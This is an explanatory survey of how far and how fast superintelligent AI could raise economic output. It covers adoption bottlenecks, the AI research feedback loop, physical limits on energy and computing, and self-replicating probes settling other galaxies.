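Governments and neighbours can stop a project however cheap the labour is. This is the only constraint on growth that people can choose to keep. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites figures from the *Economist* showing that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled in three years. A developer can try another town, and a country that permits more building may outgrow its rivals, so these obstacles will probably slow growth more in some places than in others.

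### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual, because developers have to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate these stages with programming. Language models came first, followed by code editors built on them. Individuals then started making simple apps, and software may eventually be tailored to each user.

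Each stage can only move so fast, and the last can be very slow. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernise are now clear. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They argue that an AI that improved its own design would still face external limits, and that society should keep some of those limits in place.

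*AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. One important difference is that people had to redesign factories to use electricity, which took decades, whereas AI workers could do much of the redesigning themselves. A new company could also organise itself around AI workers from the start. This reply is weaker for air traffic control, where better ideas are of little use until many institutions agree to adopt them.

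Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and they write "We do not know" about what comes after it. Their argument is therefore strongest for the years before superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible can accept most of their argument and still ask which of the external limits would last.

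The economist Daron Acemoglu's low estimate also concerns the near term. Jones and Tonetti report that he expects AI to raise total factor productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade, or less than 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade. Even the larger figure would be a modest gain for a general-purpose technology, but both are forecasts for one decade of AI, not estimates of what machines could add once they did nearly all the work.

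### Diminishing returns and too much pizza

The Foundation for American Innovation essay objects to the growth model, Y = AK, because it gives capital an exponent of exactly 1. If the true exponent is slightly lower, diminishing returns set in and growth eventually fades, while if it is slightly higher, output accelerates towards infinity. The essay therefore treats forecasts that depend on this exact value as little more than useful thought experiments.

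Erdil and Besiroglu, whose paper the essay criticises, answer that research makes growth accelerate across a much wider range of exponents. A bigger economy can support more research, and by their estimate of research's yield, growth accelerates even with an exponent as low as 0.68. The essay's objection is that this yield probably wouldn't hold if the number of AI researchers increased enormously, and it cites American research productivity, which has been halving every 13 years. But the estimate already allows for ideas getting harder to find at the past rate, so the objection succeeds only if research productivity starts to fall faster.

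An economy can also grow a great deal before its growth eventually stops. In the fastest-growing economy in the last section's table, capital grows by 35% a year. If the exponent is lowered from 1 to 0.95 and technology stays fixed, capital is still growing by 23% a year after it has increased a thousandfold. With an exponent of 0.68 and the same fixed technology, growth stops only once the economy has about 660 times its original capital and 80 times its original output.

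The essay's other main argument is that demand could limit growth. If a pizzeria keeps getting more productive, its customers will eventually get sick of pizza and want hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza may not help with hamburgers. The television host Jay Leno owns far more cars than most people, but he has only 24 hours a day to drive them. These examples are a good reason to doubt that people would buy thirty times as much of what they buy now, but a weaker reason to think they would run out of uses for wealth, since someone with enough cars may still want another ten years of good health. The essay expects AI to speed up growth temporarily, possibly dramatically, but its author struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year being sustained.

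### What GDP would miss

Some very large changes can barely affect GDP, as with the solar panels in the last section. In the consultant's equation, raising X from 10 to 100 increased output by 9%. If the automated half of the economy built rockets, the country would have ten times as many rockets and 9% more GDP. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) suggests that measured growth could even fall during full automation, even if growth were explosive in every intuitive sense. Some of the most valuable results may hardly be economic. Conversable Economist, which expects modest growth, suggests that better health could matter more to people than the effect on GDP.

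Epoch AI would therefore like some researchers to study particular technologies. They would precisely define one technology, such as a self-replicating probe that can land in another star system and launch copies of itself. They would then state how capable, numerous and fast the AI workers are and what robots they control, and estimate how long those workers would need to develop the technology. Binder's solar design is the only public example Epoch AI could find.

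Calculations of this kind have succeeded before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples, and nobody has counted the failures. Even a sound calculation usually shows only that something can be built, not when. That is still more informative than a growth rate for an argument about how much superintelligence could eventually make possible.

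### Doubling the code

Programmers already use AI heavily, so bottlenecks should be visible in their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The measure is merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes the company has accepted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounts for other changes at the company by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

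A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The company approached its target in the tenth month. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. But each reviewer now had about twice as many pull requests to check. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Even so, developers did not have to reverse or repair changes more often than before.

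This evidence gives some support to both sides of the argument about weak links, because checking became the bottleneck but AI was taking it over within months. The size of the gain is less certain, because developers chose when to start using AI. The company also gave them the tools without usage limits, and He and colleagues regard the company's results as closer to an upper bound than an average. There was barely any gain in the oldest parts of the code.

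AI's effect is harder to find across the wider economy. In a survey of over 5,000 executives, also cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The extra reviewing at the software company is good evidence that bottlenecks exist today. But people still do much of the work at the firms in both studies, so neither study can show how many bottlenecks would remain if AI could do the whole job, including deciding what software is worth writing.

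### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI companies could experience a feedback loop long before most other firms noticed one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without extra people or computing power. The product of three numbers has to exceed 1: how much algorithms improve with research effort, how much that effort grows as AI becomes more capable, and how much capability rises as algorithms improve. They put the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second has to exceed roughly 0.15.

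For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than the company's model of February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of 9% a point, well short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

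The calculation could be wrong in either direction. An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth 19%. The 15% threshold, meanwhile, assumes that research effort triples every year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than assumed, each unit of effort is achieving less, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

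A loop that passed the test might also stop early, or improve only some skills. A program that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can get at most twice as fast. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms, where it can check its results quickly, without improving much at work where success is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Long-standing problems in mathematics might then be solved, and computational chemists might find new materials, while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

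## How far could technology and output rise before physical limits stop them?

The obstacles in the last section mostly affect how fast technology improves and output grows, and have less effect on how far either could eventually go. A country that builds one railway line a decade can end up with the same network as one that builds ten, as long as it keeps building.

### Why technology might level off near its maximum

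In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture. "Possible" here means consistent with the laws of physics and the materials available. Discoveries don't change those limits, so a civilisation that lasts long enough should start to run out of important capabilities to add. Its technology would then level off near the maximum, a condition that Bostrom and colleagues call technological maturity.

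On this view, the order of research matters little. If every government stopped funding battery research, chemistry, microscopes and computers would still improve until somebody could design a far better battery with very little effort. The conjecture also covers only what people could do, and they might decide against building something even if they were able to.

The conjecture would be false if some possible technology were too hard to develop however long people tried. Bostrom argues that needing many steps would not make a technology too hard, because people can take feasible steps one at a time. The technology would have to be so complex and so intolerant of error that engineers could neither develop it by trial and error nor test its parts separately. An airliner has many parts, but engineers can run the engine on a stand before they fit it to a wing. Such barriers would keep civilisation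 near its present level only if they blocked every route to radical change, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, and Bostrom thinks that unlikely.

Research could also stop. Humanity might die out, or civilisation might keep collapsing and rebuilding, although Bostrom expects that cycle to end eventually in either extinction or a breakthrough. People might choose to stop developing technology. Their ban would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance needed to enforce it might itself transform human life. But Bostrom allows that a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance could preserve the status quo.

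Physical limits don't determine how soon technology could reach them, but superintelligence might do in decades the research that people would need thousands of years to finish. Researchers can estimate the limits by using established physics to study machines that nobody can build yet, as Tsiolkovsky did with rockets. The calculation is simplest for energy and computing.

### Counting doublings of energy use

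Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, nearly 9,000 times as much, and the Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts in total. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, so energy use would match the sunlight reaching Earth after about 13 doublings and the Sun's total output after about 44.

| Energy use equals | Doublings from today | Time at 3% growth a year | Time at one doubling a year |
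|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 13 | about 300 years | 13 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | about 1,000 years | 44 years |

*The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) describes a similar calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy. American energy use grew by an average of 2.9% a year for about 350 years, though more slowly since around 1980. Murphy assumed 2.3% growth, which multiplies energy use by ten each century, and found that people would need the Sun's whole output within 1,350 years. Fusion power would make little difference, because any energy source that kept up with such growth would have to outshine the Sun within 1,400 years. Capturing the light of every star in the galaxy would allow growth to continue until about 2,500 years from now, but nobody could reach most of those stars in time.

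The last column of the table assumes that energy supply grows as fast as robot factories that copy themselves about once a year, the speed Davidson and Hadshar estimated for present physical technology. This assumption is demanding because builders would have to add as many solar collectors around the Sun in the final year as in all the previous years combined.

### Waste heat

Earth would become too hot long before then. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it boils a kettle or moves a car, so this heat doubles whenever energy use doubles. At present it is about one six-thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs and directly warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree, far less than greenhouse gases do.

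A planet gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If nothing else about the climate changed, the average surface temperature would be

T = 288 × (1 + P/S)^(1/4)

where T is in kelvins (288 K is the present average, about 15°C), P is the waste heat and S is the sunlight absorbed, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Seven doublings of energy use would warm Earth by about 1.5°C, ten by 11°C and thirteen by nearly 70°C. At 3% growth, the first of these is about 160 years away. Melting ice and extra water vapour, which the formula leaves out, would probably make the warming worse.

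Solar panels on the ground largely avoid this problem, because they use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. But they can't collect more sunlight than arrives, so energy use on Earth can double only 7 to 13 times, whichever source people choose. A civilisation that wanted much more energy would have to move its most energy-intensive industries into space.

### What a computer could do

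Computing has far more room to improve. Its best-known limit comes from Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) must release heat of at least

k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-watt computer could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that computers can avoid some of this energy use by not erasing information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who knows the result can work out the input. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so a result of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, and erasing the information about which pair it was releases heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps, like NOT, are enough for any computation. A reversible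 computer could in principle run without using up energy, except to correct errors.

Lloyd also works out the most that a computer weighing one kilogram could do. He calls it the "ultimate laptop". Quantum mechanics limits any system with energy E to

2E ÷ (π × ħ)

simple operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. More processors would not raise the total, because each would have less energy and run more slowly. If the laptop put its entire mass to work as energy, E would be mc², about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. It could then perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, with a memory of about 10³¹ bits.

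The laptop's memory would be at around a billion degrees, like a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, as much power as the Sun gives out.

Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is a better guide. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit and could change it 10¹⁵ times a second, a computer made of them would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Small quantum computers had already stored bits on single nuclei when Lloyd was writing. According to *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, gravity lowers the ultimate laptop's maximum speed by three to nine orders of magnitude, depending on how the laptop divides up its work, but lowers the speed of the computer made of nuclei only to 10³⁹ operations a second.

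Even that may be far beyond what anyone could build. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, a computer running at 10⁴⁰ operations a second would give off more than 150 times as much power as all the sunlight reaching Earth, so it would have to be almost perfectly reversible. Getting information in and out would also be hard, since reading 10²³ bits one after another at a trillion bits a second would take thousands of years.

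A lower ceiling would not end growth much sooner, however. Lloyd started from a laptop that performed 10¹⁰ operations a second. If speed doubled every two years, which he thought highly unlikely, computers would reach 10⁴⁰ operations a second in about 200 years and the speed of the ultimate laptop in roughly 250. If practical difficulties stopped them a hundred million times below 10⁴⁰, growth would still last almost 150 years.

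Settling other galaxies would not extend the doubling for long either. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, imagine a civilisation that sends out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, radiation from too far away never arrives, and the rest loses energy on the journey. The civilisation collects about 1/64 of the energy that was within its horizon, the distance beyond which nothing happening now can ever affect it. The accelerating expansion also keeps empty space from cooling below about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, which sets a minimum for the energy per bit that Landauer's principle requires. Dividing the collected energy by that minimum gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits of processing for the entire future.

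From this, Krauss and Starkman conclude that no civilisation could keep doubling its computing power for more than 600 years. They don't show the last step, but 10¹²⁰ is about 400 doublings, which would take 600 years at 18 months each. Some of that time has already passed, and Vinding reports that Krauss later put the remainder at under 400 years. The bound assumes that the force behind the acceleration stays constant. It also assumes that processing each bit uses at least Landauer's minimum energy, so reversible computers could in principle do more computation with the same energy, but they could not store more.

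### What engineers could plausibly reach

Engineers are unlikely to get around the conservation of energy, the speed of light or Landauer's limit. But a machine that obeys all three can still be impossible to build, and Lloyd warns that people may never reach his limits, however ingenious they are. Capturing much of the Sun's output is more plausible than building his ultimate laptop. Satellites already run on solar panels, so doing this requires no new physics, only an enormous number of collectors and enough material to make them.

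Some technologies are already close to their physical limits. Electric motors and pumps are about 90% efficient and the best solar panels more than 40%, according to *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, another essay by Vinding. A perfect motor would do only 11% more work with the same electricity, and a perfect panel would produce at most two and a half times as much. Vinding remarks elsewhere that if everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would drive just as fast as before. This is a good point about existing machines, but it leaves open how many more machines a superintelligence could build, how much more energy it could supply to them, and what it could invent.

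### Why present growth cannot last

Growth of a few per cent a year can't continue for long by historical standards. Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, calculates that a world economy doubling every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years, roughly the time since farming began. Our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms. After three thousand years of such growth, each atom would have to support one person at today's standard of living.

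Slower growth would still reach physical limits, only later. Holden Karnofsky calculates in his essay *This can't go on* that after about 8,200 years of 2% annual growth, every atom in the galaxy would have to produce as much as the whole world economy does now.

An essay in The New Atlantis argues that the impossibility of endless growth on a finite planet is little more than a tautology and doesn't help much in predicting actual growth. It adds that forecasts of collapse have been consistently wrong since Thomas Malthus made his in the eighteenth century. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses physical limits to predict the next few decades of ordinary growth. The limits matter much more if growth is explosive, because an economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach them within a lifetime.

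Malthus and his successors underestimated how much food and other resources people would find. Vinding considers the physical limits much more secure because they rest on well-tested laws, though he doesn't rule out new physics that would provide more energy or allow faster-than-light travel. He also points out that the true limits could be far lower than these calculations suggest.

### Has growth already peaked?

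If growth must eventually fall to almost nothing, there has to be a time when it is fastest, and Vinding thinks that time may have passed. World output grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s. It has doubled three times since, yet it now grows by only about 3% a year. Earlier in history, he argues, three doublings had almost always brought faster growth. Computing power seems to have grown fastest between about 1990 and 2005, and the number of scientific papers between about 2000 and 2010. Vinding sees a "non-trivial" probability that growth has already peaked, but he doesn't claim that this is likely, and he accepts that much faster growth could still come.

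*Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* adds that most economists expect growth to keep declining and that progress in supercomputers has slowed since about 2013. Vinding also wrote that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs did not appear to have grown after 2018, but this argument is now out of date because developers have since trained models with far more.

The growth model described earlier explains much of the slowdown since the 1960s, because population growth has slowed and new ideas have become harder to find. Both matter greatly while people do the research, but slower population growth would matter much less if machines did it. The slowdown therefore doesn't settle whether the growth rate has peaked for good. Neither do the physical limits, which are equally consistent with a peak in 1965 and a peak in 2065.

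If growth rates have already peaked, that would not lower the physical limit either. Growing at 1% a year, energy use would reach the Sun's whole output in about 3,100 years. That would disappoint anyone hoping to see the results, but a civilisation that lasted that long would still reach that level.

### Growth without more energy or matter

One objection to these calculations is that a thing's value doesn't depend only on how much matter or energy it uses. A good song takes no more electricity to play than a bad one. Vinding considers a version based on the board game Go, which has more legal positions than there are atoms in the visible universe. If value comes from how matter is arranged, a fixed amount of matter might support an enormous economy. He answers that people pay for the arrangement they actually get. Someone who buys a song doesn't consider the other songs the same file could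 have held.

This answer shows that an arrangement isn't valuable just because it is possible, but it doesn't show that people will run out of better ones. The stronger difficulty is that everything people do uses some energy. *Economic Growth Limits*, a textbook chapter, concludes that the economy could not keep growing at any significant rate once physical growth had stopped.

Suppose that energy accounts for 10% of all spending and its supply stops growing, while population stays the same and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. After 300 years the economy is about 7,000 times larger. If the price of energy had not changed, one person could spend an average income on enough energy for a town of 70,000. Many people would want to buy much more energy, perhaps for trips to orbit, so they would bid up the price until energy was a large expense again.

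Energy would then be a weak link, like the consultant's checking in the last section. How much the economy could still grow would depend on how willing people are to accept better music and software in place of travel and warm houses. If they were willing enough, energy would no longer limit growth.

Some goods would stay scarce however advanced technology became. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post about Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, gives the example of coming first in a contest, which not everyone who wants to can do. Digital goods have much more room to grow, because computers could do far more with each joule than they do now. But every program runs on a physical machine, so even an economy made entirely of software would eventually reach the limits that Lloyd, Krauss and Starkman calculated.

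## Could automated spacecraft settle other stars and galaxies?

Bostrom and colleagues expect a technologically mature civilisation to reach other stars with probes that would copy themselves on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give the most detailed plan for such probes in *Eternity in six hours*. They conclude that about six hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send probes to every galaxy that humanity can reach.

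They study machines that nobody can build yet, as Tsiolkovsky did with rockets, and call this approach exploratory engineering. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task that can be done. Nature already contains cells that copy themselves and brains that think, so the first assumption implies that people will eventually be able to build self-replicating machines and AI. They consider both plausible within the next few millennia. A superintelligence might develop the self-replicating machines much sooner.

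### Taking Mercury apart

The plan starts with robots that mine Mercury and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. To catch all the sunlight at Mercury's distance, the collectors would have to cover 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass would provide nearly four kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg would use a much thinner film stretched over struts.

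The robots begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the power goes to launching material into space, and factories take five years to turn it into collectors and put them in the right orbit. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. With these figures, a square kilometre of collectors supplies enough energy in a year to lift the material for more than a hundred others. The robots would use up the planet in 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four. If every step took ten times as long, they would still finish in just over three centuries.

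Energy is a small part of the difficulty of dismantling Mercury, since the Sun gives out enough in 80 minutes to lift all of the planet's material out of its gravity. It would be much harder to build a mining industry that could run, repair and expand itself without people, on a planet that gets hotter the deeper the robots dig.

### A thirty-gram passenger

Estimates for the mass of the part of the probe that copies itself range from 30 grams to 500 tonnes. Robert Freitas designed one in 1980 that weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to make a copy. Armstrong and Sandberg keep that mass as an upper limit but choose 30 grams, including the AI and the arms. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, and it grows into an oak that makes more acorns. But this comparison makes a small replicator look easier to build than it is, because an acorn grows in soil, with air and water around it, and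 doesn't need to make computer chips.

Most of a probe's weight would be its brakes. A rocket that burns fuel to slow down loses a speed of

c × tanh(w/c × ln(m₀/m₁))

where c is the speed of light, w is the effective exhaust speed, and m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after braking. The function tanh keeps the answer below c. For a fusion rocket w is about 8% of light speed, so stopping from 80% of light speed takes a starting mass about 450,000 times the final one. Thirty grams of passenger need nearly 14 tonnes of rocket.

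A rocket's mass depends heavily on how much energy its fuel releases. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rocket weighs about 31 tonnes if it has to stop from half the speed of light, but it would weigh nearly 10,000 tonnes if its fuel released half as much energy. They admit that fission efficiency may be their least conservative assumption, but they also leave out ways to brake without fuel, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the destination galaxy's magnetic field.

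A fusion rocket that had to speed itself up as well as slow itself down would weigh about six million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore propose launching the probe with equipment that stays behind, such as a coilgun, which uses magnets to pull the probe along a barrel. They assume that half the energy supplied to the launcher ends up in the probe.

### Checking the six hours

| Brakes | Launch speed | Probe mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes sent | Energy needed | Time to collect it |
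|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 230 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The paper's title comes from the fusion row, and the calculation is correct. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 8.2 × 10³⁰ joules in six hours. The collectors turn a third of that into useful energy, and the launchers pass on half of it, which leaves 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. At its present rate, humanity would take about 13 billion years to use as much energy as the Sun gives out in six hours.

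Six hours is how long the Sun would take to produce the energy for the launches, which could themselves take longer. Finishing in six hours would require firing 70,000 probes a second. Armstrong and Sandberg do not design the launcher in detail. Even at 100,000 times Earth's gravity, a probe would need a barrel about as long as the distance from Mercury to the Sun to reach 80% of light speed, so they suggest laser or particle beams instead. With the 500-tonne replicator rather than the 30-gram one, the fusion version would need 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still brief compared with the journey.

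Dust could also destroy probes. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about 31 unshielded probes would have to set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and their plan sends 40. If dangerous dust were ten times as common, roughly 700 trillion would be needed, because the chance of a safe journey falls exponentially with the amount of dust.

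These figures also assume that each probe folds up to a front of only one square centimetre. Even if it were as dense as iron, a 15-tonne probe that thin would be 19 kilometres long. By the same formula, a probe with a front of one square metre would meet thousands of dangerous specks on the longest trips. The heavier probes would therefore need good shielding. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a light shield flying ahead of the probe, with a magnetic field behind the shield, but their calculation does not rely on this.

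On arrival, the replicator lands on an asteroid, unfolds solar panels and starts extracting materials. It builds an industry, makes a new Dyson swarm and sends slower probes to the other stars in its galaxy. A chain of two or three launches, starting from the Sun, can then reach nearly every star.

### From drawings to hardware

Engineers already make solar panels, light mirrors and small magnetic launchers, and Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could set up a small mine on Mercury today if it were willing to pay. But nobody has built a fusion rocket, stored kilograms of antimatter or made electronics that still work after a billion years. Every other step depends on full automation, because no human workforce could take a planet apart or build a factory in another galaxy. Superintelligence would help most with automation and with the designs, but it would not change physical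 limits such as the amount of dust in space or the energy in a kilogram of uranium.

As of October 2026, no spacecraft had copied itself or reached another star. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest one. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push gram-sized craft to a fifth of light speed with lasers, began in 2016 with a promised $100 million. *Scientific American* reported in 2025 that the project had spent only a small fraction of the money and was on hold. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) quotes the engineer Alex Ellery, whose group has 3D-printed electric motors and believes it could make them from materials found in space. Orbital computing has attracted more commercial interest. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia AI chip in November 2025, and Google announced plans that month to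 launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. These would run on sunlight collected in space, as a Dyson swarm would, but people would build them on Earth and launch them by rocket.

### How much of the universe is within reach?

The accelerating expansion of space limits which galaxies probes can reach. Beyond a certain distance, the gap between a probe and its destination grows too fast for the probe ever to close it. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that this limit is 16.5 billion light years away for anything that leaves today at the speed of light. The sphere inside it contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those we can observe.

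The sphere of reachable galaxies has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so each year the sphere loses about one part in five billion of its volume. That is roughly three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars a second. A delay of a million years would put 0.02% of the galaxies now reachable out of reach. A delay of 100 million years would put 2% out of reach, and a billion years 20%. After about 150 billion years, nobody could leave the Local Group, the Milky Way's small cluster of 55 galaxies.

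In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) therefore rejects a "grand strategy of haste". Waiting a year would gain more than it lost if it raised the chance of a successful launch by more than one part in five billion. This comparison assumes that the share lost matters more than the number of stars lost, which is Ord's view for most purposes. It also counts only the loss of distant galaxies, and people alive now could have different reasons to hurry.

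Speed matters far more than an early start. Ord assumes that ships stop to refuel and speed up again, so a ship travelling at half the speed of light gets half as far as light does and can reach an eighth of the volume that light can. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate a steeper drop, from 4.1 billion galaxies at 99% of light speed to 116 million at 50%, because their probes coast all the way and the expansion of space gradually slows them down.

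Bostrom and colleagues' estimate of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars is consistent with what the coasting probes could reach. If an average galaxy has 50 billion stars, the slowest probes could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars and the fastest about 2 × 10²⁰. Ord's own range is higher, at 10²¹ to 10²³, because he counts everything that light could reach and includes more faint galaxies.

All these numbers assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. If it weakened enough, there would be no fixed limit to how far a probe could go. Ord doubts that this would give any civilisation endless resources, since most matter may decay before anyone reaches it and other civilisations would eventually claim their own regions.

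### Has somebody else got there first?

The star count also assumes that the stars are unoccupied, but if settling galaxies is as easy as Armstrong and Sandberg claim, another civilisation could have done it already. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues where everybody was, and the puzzle became known as the Fermi paradox. According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), Michael Hart was apparently the first to publish the argument that aliens do not exist because they are not here, in 1975. Centauri Dreams reports that Hart thought a civilisation travelling at a tenth of light speed could spread through the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years. Frank Tipler later based the argument on self-replicating machines instead of settlers, and concluded that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe.

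Travel between galaxies makes the puzzle harder. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes moving at half the speed of light could have reached us from over 2.5 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. The puzzle would largely remain even if most civilisations preferred to stay at home, because a single exception would be enough, such as a religious group or a minority trying to escape its rulers.

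Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, reply that the paradox comes from false confidence. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for factors such as the share of planets where life begins. The paper gives an example with nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the best guess of 0.1 for each gives one civilisation per billion stars, or about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be less than one in 10⁴³. If you instead pick each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, but in many cases several factors are so small that there are none.

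Scientists are far less certain about the real factors, particularly how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52% before considering that we have seen nobody, and between 53% and 99.6% afterwards. For the observable universe, the chance of being alone rises from 38% to between 39% and 85%. The low figures are based only on failed searches for radio signals from nearby stars. The high ones treat the lack of settlement as evidence, which is reasonable only if civilisations would spread when they could.

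These percentages depend on the assumption that the rate at which life begins is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, and someone who is sure that life starts easily will not accept that assumption. But if Sandberg and colleagues are right, the empty sky strengthens the case for space settlement, because the stars are probably unoccupied and the absence of visitors gives little reason to think that interstellar travel is impossible or that civilisations destroy themselves.

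An empty sky is weaker evidence against fast-spreading civilisations than against slow ones. According to Ord, a civilisation spreading towards us at half the speed of light has already covered half the distance by the time we can first see it. One spreading at nearly the speed of light would reach us almost as soon as we could see it.

### Kipping's nearly full universe

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, a preprint, asks how few launches it would take to fill the universe. His model has only three settings, which are how often a galaxy produces an expanding technology, how fast that technology spreads and when the first one could appear. He assumes that it leaves no room for observers like us in the galaxies it takes over. The share of galaxies taken over by now is

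1 − e^(−kλ)

where λ is how often galaxies produce such a technology, and k depends on the other two settings. At a tenth of light speed, and with a first possible launch 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full if one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would do. A tenfold increase in λ takes the universe from half full to 99.9% full, while a tenfold cut leaves it only 7% full. Kipping argues that λ must therefore be extremely small for us to find ourselves in an empty region.

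He admits that our existence may prove much less than this. If the technology leaves no room for observers, we could only have appeared in an empty region, however rare such regions are. On another way of reasoning, we should expect to live in the kind of universe that produces many observers like us. Their number would be proportional to λ × e^(−kλ), since a higher λ means more civilisations but less free space. This number peaks when kλ is 1, which makes the universe 63% full. Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is correct.

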